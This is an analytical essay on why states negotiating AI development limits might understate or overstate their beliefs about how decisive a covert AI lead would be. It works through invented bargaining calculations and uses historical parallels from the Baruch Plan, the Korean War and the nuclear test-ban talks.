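# Strategic misrepresentation of beliefs about AI takeoff in verification negotiations

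## How a belief about AI takeoff becomes a bargaining position

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately misstating, for advantage in a negotiation, something the other side cannot check. A seller does it when he hides how badly he needs the money, and a government does it when it understates its missile stockpile before talks on missile limits. States that negotiate limits on advanced artificial intelligence will have similar facts to hide, such as the size of a data centre or the results of an unpublished test. They will also be able to misstate their opinion about what the technology will do, which is a less usual thing to misrepresent.

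A government's view of how decisive AI could be matters for verification, the inspections and monitoring by which the parties to an agreement check on one another. No verification system catches every breach, so negotiators have to settle how large a chance of missing one they will accept. If a hidden AI project could win its owner a few months of commercial advantage, a fairly loose system will do. If it could win lasting dominance over every other state, missing even one project might be unacceptable. A government's view therefore affects how closely it should want to inspect its rivals and how closely they should want to inspect it, so it has reasons to misstate that view. There are arguments that states will understate how decisive AI could be and arguments that they will overstate it, but they may also mostly say what they think and simply disagree.

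Hardly anyone has written on this exact problem. Most of the relevant material comes from general bargaining theory, nuclear arms control and calculations with invented inputs. There is almost no evidence from negotiations over AI limits because so few have taken place.

### Takeoff, decisive advantage and the detection standard

Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises steeply, for instance because AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. People disagree about how fast and how far capability would rise. A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals.

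A takeoff need not give anyone a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for one. First, military capability has to jump extremely rapidly, because if progress were gradual, other states would keep up with their own projects or see where things were heading and interfere. Second, the new systems must be able to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities has not decisively lost. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a more demanding definition, under which the leading state prevails in every form of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. They think it "not at all clear" that such a position is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable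 level, and several hard technical conditions would have to hold at once. They add that rivals might expect any such advantage to be temporary.

A government's *decisiveness belief*, or p, is the probability it privately assigns to a covert AI lead proving decisive. A covert program is AI development that a state hides from the other parties, in breach of an agreement or before one exists. A government could think that the winner of an open race would dominate the world, but that no project small enough to hide would achieve that. Katzke and Futerman call secret development of this kind "likely impossible given the scale required". Two governments could therefore agree completely about takeoff and still hold very different values of p, because they disagree about submarines or about how much computing power fits in a tunnel.

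The *detection standard*, d, is the negotiated probability with which a violation must be detected in time to respond. How much time that allows is uncertain. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and cites a frontier data centre that was built in around four months. He uses the building time to propose four months' notice before a state leaves an agreement. Detection is a different question, but the figures give a sense of scale. An inspectorate that needs a year to confirm a suspicion could eventually detect nearly every violation and still have a d close to zero.

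### What a state can misstate

A government will probably make a vague statement that implies a value for p rather than ever announce a number, and that statement can be false in more than one way.

A negotiating state may misstate its private evidence. For example, it can conceal that an unreleased model did months of research work in a week, or invent such a result. It may also misstate its interpretation of public evidence. Both sides can read the same published test scores, and one can privately conclude that a steep takeoff is near while telling the other that progress is about to level off. Finally, a state may misstate its intentions, including whether it would run a covert program if it could and what it would do to its rivals if the program worked.

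Patell and Guest's list of what America's adversaries may be unsure of nearly matches this division. Adversaries might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Whether such an advantage is possible is mostly a matter of interpretation. Whether a country is on track to get one depends heavily on evidence inside its laboratories, and what it would do with the advantage is a matter of intention.

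The division matters because a remedy for one kind of misstatement may do nothing about another. An inspector can, at least in principle, look at test results, but nobody can inspect an interpretation. A government that really expects progress to stall looks just like one that is pretending to. Intentions also change. Patell and Guest point out that the officials who make a promise may leave, or may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach, so even an honest statement of intent can become outdated.

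### What the belief does to the numbers

Finke notes that one could treat the important states as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about AI and work out what terms they would prefer, but he keeps his own discussion qualitative. The two calculations below are a crude attempt at the quantitative version. Every input is invented and the units are arbitrary, so only the general shape of the results deserves any weight.

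Take first a state that is wondering whether to cheat. Let G be its gain if a covert program escapes detection and proves decisive, and g its much smaller gain if the program escapes detection and gives only an ordinary advantage. Its expected gain from an undetected program, V, is then

V = pG + (1−p)g.

Let L be what it loses if the others catch it in time, through sanctions, damage to its reputation or the collapse of the agreement. With probability 1−d it gets away with the program and gains V, and with probability d it loses L. Cheating doesn't pay if (1−d)V is no larger than dL, which rearranges to

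d ≥ V/(V+L).

With G = 100, g = 1 and L = 10, V is 1 if the state is certain that a covert lead would not be decisive (p = 0), and a detection probability of 0.09 is enough to deter it. At p = 0.05, V is 5.95. The required detection probability rises to 0.37 at p = 0.05 and to 0.83 at p = 0.5.

Now take a state that is afraid of somebody else cheating. Let q be the probability, in its own estimate, that the rival runs a covert program, H the harm that it suffers if the rival's lead proves decisive, and R the largest expected loss that it will put up with as the price of having an agreement at all. The risk left over after inspections is (1−d) × q × p × H. The state accepts the agreement if this is no more than R, which gives

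d ≥ 1 − R/(qpH).

With q = 0.2, H = 100 and R = 2, a state that believes p = 0.05 expects a loss of 1 without inspections. That is below its tolerance of 2, so it needs no detection. A state that believes p = 0.5 expects a loss of 10 without inspections and needs a detection probability of 0.80 to reduce that to 2.

The same inputs give the following for a wider range of beliefs:

| Decisiveness belief (p) | d needed to deter a potential cheater | d needed to satisfy a potential victim |
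|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | none (exactly at its limit) |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The detection probability needed to deter a cheater is most sensitive to p, the probability of a decisive lead, when p is small. It quadruples as p rises from 0 to 0.05, but increases by only 0.08 as p rises from 0.5 to 1. This is because the decisive prize is a hundred times the ordinary one, so even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. Diplomatic language is too imprecise to convey small differences in p. Two delegations could both truthfully call a decisive lead "unlikely", one meaning 1% and the other 10%. On these numbers, deterring the first would require a detection probability of about 0.17, and deterring the second 0.52.

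The results also depend a good deal on the penalty, L. If L rises from 10 to 100, a d of only 0.34 is enough to deter the state that holds p = 0.5, so harsh punishment can substitute for good inspection. But harsh punishment may not be available. Finke assumes that great powers which signed such an agreement would face only minor material consequences for breaking it, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Patell and Guest, writing about promises of restraint, observe that sums that are very large by today's standards might look trivial to a state on the verge of AI-driven growth. If they are right, G is much larger than L in realistic cases, and deterrence depends mainly on d.

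(Both formulas leave out plenty. They treat states as indifferent to risk, they allow one attempt at cheating, and they suppose that detection in time wipes out the whole gain. A victim that also worried about the ordinary advantage g would want some detection even at p = 0.)

### The same belief counts twice

A state that thinks a hidden lead would be decisive has a stronger motive to build one and a stronger reason to fear that its rival is building one. Katzke and Futerman argue more broadly that the assumption that motivates a state to race also gives its rivals grounds to see its project as a threat to their existence, and possibly to attack it.

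In a negotiation, every party is both a potential cheater and a potential victim. Suppose that state A privately holds p = 0.5 and state B holds p = 0.05, with the other inputs as before. As potential victims, A wants a detection probability of 0.80 for inspections in B, while B wants no inspections in A. Yet A is the more dangerous of the two, since only a detection probability of at least 0.83 would deter it. B is unconcerned only because it put the chance of A cheating at 0.2, which it might not have done if it had known what A believes.

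Suppose B finds out and concludes that A will certainly cheat unless something stops it. B's q rises from 0.2 to 1, and the detection probability it requires rises from zero to 0.60, even though its own opinion of AI hasn't changed. A can't easily argue for strict inspections in B without explaining what it is afraid of, and that explanation gives B a reason to want strict inspections in A too. Alternatively, A can keep quiet and settle for weaker inspections than it thinks safe. A belief about takeoff becomes a bargaining position because, once a state voices it, the other side will draw conclusions about that state as well as about AI.

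One good objection to the claim that the belief always counts twice is that a state may think a takeoff would be decisive and also think that nobody, itself included, could control the result. Katzke and Futerman argue that these opinions belong together, because a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap, which is the scenario in which losing control is, in theory, most likely. They conclude that informed states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to race. In the numbers above, suppose that the owner of a decisive system has an even chance of losing control of it, and would lose 100 if that happened. The average value of the prize then falls from 100 to zero. At p = 0.5, a detection probability of about 0.05 now deters the cheater, while the victim still wants 0.80, and perhaps more, since a system that has escaped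 its owner could hurt the victim too. On those assumptions, the belief is almost entirely a reason for fear.

Nuclear arms control is a partial precedent. Finke argues that many governments signed nuclear treaties because they strongly believed that nuclear war posed an unacceptable risk, and that this belief led them to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or an intrusion on their sovereignty. (He cites Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or more.) But that danger was common to everyone, and it is much less obvious that a government would welcome inspectors if it believed that whoever reaches powerful AI first wins. Its willingness to accept inspections may therefore depend heavily on which belief it holds, and a government that says "AI will be enormously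 powerful" could hold either.

### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but so far not about limits on developing it. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (both official texts are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind, so the American name does not imply a claim about takeoff.

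Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the two governments' incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Such a threshold covers only what a state volunteers, which would not include a covert program. It is therefore not a detection standard, though the two are easy to confuse. The mechanism was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

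On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout pledged greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times).

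The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the announcement included no details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is much more general than Bessent's version.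 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work in practice.

None of these accounts mentions a detection standard or inspections. The governments may have gone further in private, but there is no public cap on AI development to verify, so there is nothing for a d to apply to. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions would be a strange place to start, since it concerns how armies use AI and not who develops it. Researchers outside government are working on verification. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what the two countries could and could not verify together. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

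The two governments are likely to exchange opinions about AI risk well before anyone proposes a number of inspectors. Specialists who spoke to VOA after the September summit thought the most realistic early result was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI. If so, each side will already have put some version of its beliefs on record, and a delegation that later wants strict or loose inspections will have to reconcile that demand with what its government said at the start.

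Some of that record already exists. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), an article for The Epoch Times, reports that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the 20 November press conference where he announced the guardrails. He was talking about an open race, not a hidden program. Taken literally and applied to a hidden program, the remark would put p close to 1. At that value, the invented numbers above require a detection probability of about 0.9, whether the aim is to deter a cheater or to reassure a victim. Xi's reported words imply no particular value of p, and analysts dispute what Beijing believes. It is also unclear whether Trump's remark is evidence of what Washington believes, since a president has reasons to say such a thing to American reporters that have little to do with his private estimate of the odds.

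## The case that states will understate how decisive they think AI is

A government that privately thinks a hidden AI lead would be decisive has good reasons to deny it. It can argue that AI is just another useful technology, which nobody would risk sanctions and disgrace to build in secret, so inspectors can come less often and look at less. Playing AI down also avoids alarming rivals, who would want stricter inspections if they learned what the government really believed.

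A state that understates how decisive it thinks AI is may also win concessions. The main benefit of an agreement to a frightened state is safety. A state that claims not to be frightened can say that it gains nothing from the agreement, that it would be giving up useful research to calm another state's fears, and that it wants something in return, such as access to advanced chips. This reason to understate is weaker than the others, because the other side can reply that restraint isn't worth much from a state that had no interest in racing anyway.

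### What the lie is worth

Take a state with a true p of 0.5. With the same invented inputs as before, it takes a detection probability of 0.83 to deter it. Suppose it claims that its p is 0.05, and the others believe it and settle for 0.37. It now has a 63% chance of getting away with a covert program worth 50.5 to it, and a 37% chance of losing 10:

0.63 × 50.5 − 0.37 × 10 ≈ 28.

If the state had told the truth, it would have gained nothing by cheating, so the lie is worth about 28 units, more than a quarter of the value of the decisive prize.

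How well understating p works depends largely on whether other governments believe the claim, and it works best on those that already think p is low. A detection probability of 0.37 deters a state that really believes p = 0.05, but a state that is lying about this will cheat. If the other government believes p = 0.5, its expected loss from a lying partner is 0.63 × 0.5 × 100 = 31.5. It tolerates an expected loss of only 2, so it can accept a detection probability of 0.37 only if it thinks the chance of a lie is about 6% or less. If it believes p = 0.05, its expected loss from a lying partner is only 3.15, and it can accept 0.37 even if it thinks a lie is more likely than not.

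### Stalin and the Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy from the mine onward and have inspectors to investigate violations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that Baruch also wanted set penalties for violators and wanted to stop countries from using their UN veto to escape them. The United States would eliminate its own stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

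The Soviet Union had a bomb program to hide. Stalin had launched it as a crash effort in August 1945, according to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary on cables from his files. He told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, that money was not a problem and offered him anything he wanted (TheArticle, *Stalin's bomb*). Inspectors who started at the uranium mines would have had a good chance of finding the program.

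Three months after Baruch's speech, Stalin publicly belittled the bomb. Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the Sunday Times, sent him written questions on 17 September, and the Soviet press printed the answers on 24 September. Werth asked whether the American monopoly on the bomb was one of the main threats to peace. According to the American embassy's translation, sent in Durbrow's telegram *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, Stalin replied that he did not think the bomb as serious a force as certain politicians did. He said atom bombs "are designed to frighten the weak-nerved" and could not determine the outcome of a war. A second translation, Stalin's *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth* (1946), has the same substance in different words.

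In late October Stalin answered another set of questions, from Hugh Baillie, president of the United Press news agency. Baillie (1946) reported him as saying that Russia did not have the atom bomb or any similar weapon. This was true, since Kurchatov did not deliver a bomb until August 1949, but it left out the crash program to build one. When Baillie asked what he thought of the bomb as an instrument of war, Stalin referred him to the reply to Werth, as the transcript in the Digital Archive shows.

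Stalin dismissed the atomic bomb in public while spending freely on it in secret, during negotiations over inspections for it. It's not clear that he was misstating his belief, or that he gained anything by it, so this is a weaker example of understatement than it first appears.

Stalin's crash program is good evidence that he badly wanted a bomb, but weaker evidence that he thought a few bombs, all the United States had in 1946, could decide a war. In the same answer to Werth, he also conceded that the American monopoly "creates a threat" and predicted that it could not last long, so a reader could guess that the Soviet Union might be working on its own bomb.

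His motive probably had little to do with inspectors either. The Wilson Center commentary says he wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly, and refusing to look scared was a sensible way to do that. A state that is behind in AI might similarly play down the technology's importance to blunt the leader's threats, regardless of what it wanted from a verification agreement.

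The dismissal didn't loosen the proposed inspections, and the pressure was, if anything, to tighten them. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. Stalin told Baillie that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for containing nothing about control, and suggested adding special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the idea two days later.

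The Commission's final report still included Baruch's proposals. On 31 December ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had no prospect of adoption, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The veto let Stalin escape inspection without persuading anyone that the bomb was unimportant. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal in June 1946, concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, Stalin would have got the same result even if he had been candid about how important he thought the bomb was.

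There is little sign that these statements deceived anyone. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, found the tone of the Werth answers agreeable but said the real test would be how Soviet diplomats behaved at the conference table. By 1 November it thought little had happened to justify the hopes the answers had raised. When Molotov announced in November 1947 that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, Time's *Atomic Age* remarked that American scientists and political spokesmen had been saying so for two years. The Soviet test came sooner than American intelligence had predicted, but secrecy about the program explains that error better than a newspaper interview does.

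Once Stalin had atomic bombs of his own, he stopped playing them down as weapons that only frighten people with weak nerves. In October 1951 he confirmed to Pravda that the Soviet Union had recently tested one, and said it would test more as part of its plan for defence against attack by the "Anglo-American aggressive bloc" (Stalin (1951), in *J. V. Stalin replies to 'Pravda' Correspondent on the Atomic Weapon*).

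Mao Zedong's case is weaker still. In August 1946 he told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was a paper tiger, something that looks terrible but isn't. In 1955 China's leaders decided to build one, and China tested it in October 1964. But in 1946 Mao was leading one side of a civil war and nobody was proposing to inspect him, so he had no inspection terms to influence. He may have been trying to encourage his followers. He may also have meant it and changed his mind over the next nine years, during which China fought the United States in Korea.

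### Slantchev's model of feigned weakness

The Korean War contains a much better example of a strong state passing itself off as a weak one. In the autumn of 1950, UN forces under Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea, and Washington had to judge whether China would intervene. China issued warnings through channels the Americans distrusted, and hid its preparations. In late November the American command estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" in the country, but there were more than 300,000 troops. They had marched in over mountain roads, standing still whenever an aircraft passed, and they shattered MacArthur's offensive. But if China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, it might have done so without a fight by showing them its army.

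In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains this choice with a model of two states that dispute a prize worth 1. The challenger is either strong or weak, and only the challenger knows which. It makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the defender refuses, it decides whether to pay for extra mobilization, which is worthwhile only against a strong challenger, and then they fight. A strong challenger therefore wants to look strong while bargaining, because that wins larger concessions, but if war comes it is better off having looked weak, because the defender is then less likely to have mobilized further.

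To illustrate the solution with invented numbers, suppose war costs each side 0.05 and mobilization costs the defender another 0.1. A strong challenger wins with probability 0.9 if the defender hasn't mobilized and 0.6 if it has. For a weak challenger, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. If s is the defender's estimate of the chance that the challenger is strong, mobilizing reduces the challenger's chance of winning by 0.3s + 0.05(1−s). This exceeds the cost of 0.1 when s is above 0.2.

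Suppose the defender begins with s = 0.5. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, a weak challenger always demands 0.31 of the prize. A strong challenger demands 0.75 three times out of four, which reveals its strength, and if the defender refuses, it mobilizes. Otherwise the strong challenger also demands 0.31. After a demand of 0.31, the defender calculates that the chance of facing a strong challenger is (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.2, just low enough that it doesn't mobilize.

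The strong challenger will settle for the smaller demand because the defender accepts it more often and, on refusing it, fights unprepared. In one version of the equilibrium, the defender refuses the large demand 85% of the time and the small one 50% of the time. The two are then worth the same to a strong challenger:

- large demand: 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.58
- small demand: 0.50 × 0.31 + 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.58

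(The 0.55 and 0.85 are its chances of winning, less the cost of war.)

In a verification negotiation, the strong challenger corresponds to a state that secretly thinks a covert lead would be decisive, and mobilization corresponds to strict inspection. This is an analogy, since the model is about war, but Slantchev says the mechanism applies wherever a threat might provoke a response that makes the threat less effective. He also warns against treating the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. By the same reasoning, a government's silence about decisive AI is poor evidence that the government isn't thinking about it.

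One of his results is evidence against the understatement view. The strong side attempts deception less often as the benefit of succeeding rises. If surprise gives the strong challenger a 0.95 chance of winning instead of 0.9, the defender has more to lose from being wrong, so it finds mobilization worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion (about 0.17), and the challenger feigns weakness 20% of the time instead of 25%. A rival that thinks covert AI might be decisive would similarly want strict inspection even after hearing a fairly convincing claim that nobody is interested. Deception is also harder in the AI case because a government can form its own opinion about whether AI will be decisive, while the defender in the model can only infer the challenger's strength from its demand.

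### Suspicion of Beijing

Several American writers and former officials already suspect China of something like this. In 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. A state would behave this way if it wanted concessions in exchange for restraint it called unimportant, but also if it really did find the worries academic and the export controls infuriating.

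Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in those talks, doubts that Beijing is uninterested in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can) or ignorant of its risks. He told the newspaper that China's lag was not a deliberate strategy, citing the heads of Chinese laboratories who complain openly about a shortage of computing power, some of whom say they may never catch up. Their complaints are decent evidence that Chinese companies want to be at the frontier, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks a covert lead would achieve. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, was describing suspicion in the American AI industry when he asked whether China's professed focus on applications might be "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".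 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks that Beijing really is less convinced than Washington.

Remler still recommends talks with China in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which he wrote with Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They recommend talks even though they call Beijing's poor compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement a "cause for vigilance."

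The Los Angeles Times also suggests that talks could follow a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins a handicap and larger concessions. It mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which produced agreements that Washington now thinks disadvantaged American companies. Washington's regret doesn't show that China got those terms by claiming to be behind. Claiming to be behind is also different from claiming that a lead doesn't matter. A state that is well behind could think the leader is about to rule the world, and would then have good reason to want strict inspections of the leader.

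So far, appearing to be behind in AI hasn't gained China much. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Export controls aren't treaty terms, but they are what the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to talk about.

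Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) make the strongest claim. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with the Soviet record on arms control. These precedents show that states do cheat, but they can't establish what China intends to do about AI. The account is also hard to reconcile with the suspicion about Geneva, because it describes a Beijing that is keen on limits, whereas the Americans in Geneva met a delegation that didn't want to discuss the danger.

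Their argument also implies that lying about takeoff would achieve little. They think proprietary AI models make effective verification impossible. If that's right, the detection probability is close to zero whatever anyone says about takeoff, and a state that cheats has no need to lie about its p. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, takes a similar view, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Officials who think this way are unlikely to grant lighter inspections just because a Chinese delegate says AI is overrated, and are more likely to refuse the agreement.

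### What understatement costs

A state that plays down AI gives up some of its ability to deter rivals. Suppose it discovers a rival's hidden project and threatens drastic retaliation unless the project stops. The threat is less believable if the state has spent years calling such projects unimportant than if it has always called them a danger to its existence.

A state that understates p also weakens its case for inspecting its rival. The state in the example, with its true p of 0.5, wants inspections of others to have a detection probability of 0.80, but its stated p of 0.05 would justify no inspections. If the agreement applies one standard to both sides, inspections of the rival will have the same 0.37 detection probability that the state negotiated for inspections of itself. If it puts the chance of the rival cheating at 0.2, its expected loss is 0.63 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 6.3, which is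 more than three times what it says it can tolerate, though still much less than the 28 it expects to gain.

But the rival may be lying too. If it also privately holds p = 0.5, the weak standard won't deter it either, and its chance of cheating rises from 0.2 to 1. The first state's expected loss is then 31.5, which is more than it gains from its own covert program. Subtracting the loss from the gain is crude, because two states can't both win a decisive advantage. On these numbers, lying stops benefiting the first state once the chance that the rival cheats is above about 0.9. If both states lie to get a weaker standard, both could end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

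States would also find it hard to understate AI's importance consistently, because a government that wants its companies and ministries to take AI seriously has to tell them so, and foreigners can listen. The Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders think Beijing's guidance to its companies reveals its real intentions. Some official Chinese statements also stress AI's importance. In September 2026 a top official called it the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

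This difficulty is worse for some governments than for others. Slantchev argues that open political debate makes it hard for democracies to feign weakness, which may put them at a disadvantage in a crisis. An American president who has said that whoever wins in AI wins overall can't plausibly tell inspectors that AI hardly matters. Understatement should therefore appeal most to a closed state facing an open one. If the closed state expects leaks and a free press to expose any secret American project, it loses little by accepting weak inspections on both sides.

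## The case that states will overstate how decisive they think AI is

A government that privately thinks a hidden AI lead would achieve little may still benefit from claiming to fear one greatly. On the same invented inputs as before, a state with a true p of 0.05 needs no detection at all, but by claiming a p of 0.5 it can demand a detection probability of 0.80.

Those inspections would hardly make it safer. They would cut its expected loss from 1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.8, whereas the state that understated its p in the earlier example stood to gain 28. A state that overstates therefore probably wants something the formula leaves out. It might want to see inside its rival's laboratories, wreck the talks, stay ahead, or help somebody at home get money or avoid regulation.

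### Who would exaggerate, and what for

Inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what the history of arms control implies for AI, considers what else a monitor could learn while checking the size of a training run, the computation that produces a new model: how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. A leading state would like to know how close its rival is, and a trailing state would like to copy what works. If inspections run both ways, the trailing state probably learns more, so a leader that exaggerates to gain such information would want to inspect without being inspected.

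People who oppose any treaty may exaggerate for a different reason, which is to make the verification requirement too hard to meet. If an opponent claims that p is 0.5, the requirement is 0.80, and if he also claims that the rival is certain to cheat, it rises to 0.96. There may be no inspectorate that can meet that requirement, and the opponent can then say that he was only asking for a treaty that works. Daley expects some demands of this kind in AI talks, and calls them "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Opponents who don't run the government can also make these demands if it needs their consent, as with a third of the US Senate.

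A leading state might also exaggerate to preserve its lead, by saying AI is so dangerous that everyone must stop where they are. This is hard to do convincingly. Daley points out that a leader that really expected a durable, decisive advantage would have no incentive to join even a monitoring scheme, because warning its rivals would weaken that advantage. A leader that says AI would be decisive but offers to stop before gaining that advantage needs to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that it fears losing control of the technology. A leader with this motive also can't set an impossible standard, since it needs the treaty to pass.

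Laboratories and ministries can gain from exaggerating how decisive AI is even without a treaty. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more government funding, are the loudest proponents of the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins a lasting advantage. He thinks the argument that America can't regulate its laboratories because China won't slow down is factually wrong, since China regulates its AI industry heavily. Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make someone insincere, and that applies equally to Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

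A defence ministry could use the same claim to win a larger budget. The US Air Force did something similar in the late 1950s, when it forecast a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. (It was exaggerating the rival's strength, perhaps sincerely, and not the importance of the weapon.)

These domestic claims can become foreign policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general American worries about the misuse of advanced AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. If officials came to believe what the industry told them, they weren't misrepresenting their beliefs when they repeated it, even if the industry was self-interested.

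### The test ban talks of 1958–63

The best-known dispute over exaggeration in arms control concerned nuclear tests. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in Geneva that October.

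The agreement among the scientists didn't last long. In January 1959 the American side reported that its latest underground tests suggested small explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Later that year it raised a second difficulty, cavity decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the same bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush them and the wave is much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could pass for a 1-kiloton one.

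Nobody had tried this with a nuclear weapon. The cavity's volume has to be proportional to the size of the explosion, so hiding a large test would mean secretly digging an enormous hole. In 1966, after the talks were over, the United States set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the seismic signal was about 70 times smaller. Decoupling therefore worked, but its effect in that test was much weaker than the highest estimate.

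Daley uses the episode to illustrate an argument by Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion about what counts as adequate verification, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and sometimes they use real uncertainty strategically. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions about geology, digging and concealment that most favored a cheater, then insist that any remaining possibility of evasion made the ban unacceptable. Supporters could stress how hard evasion would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's preferred standard followed from the science.

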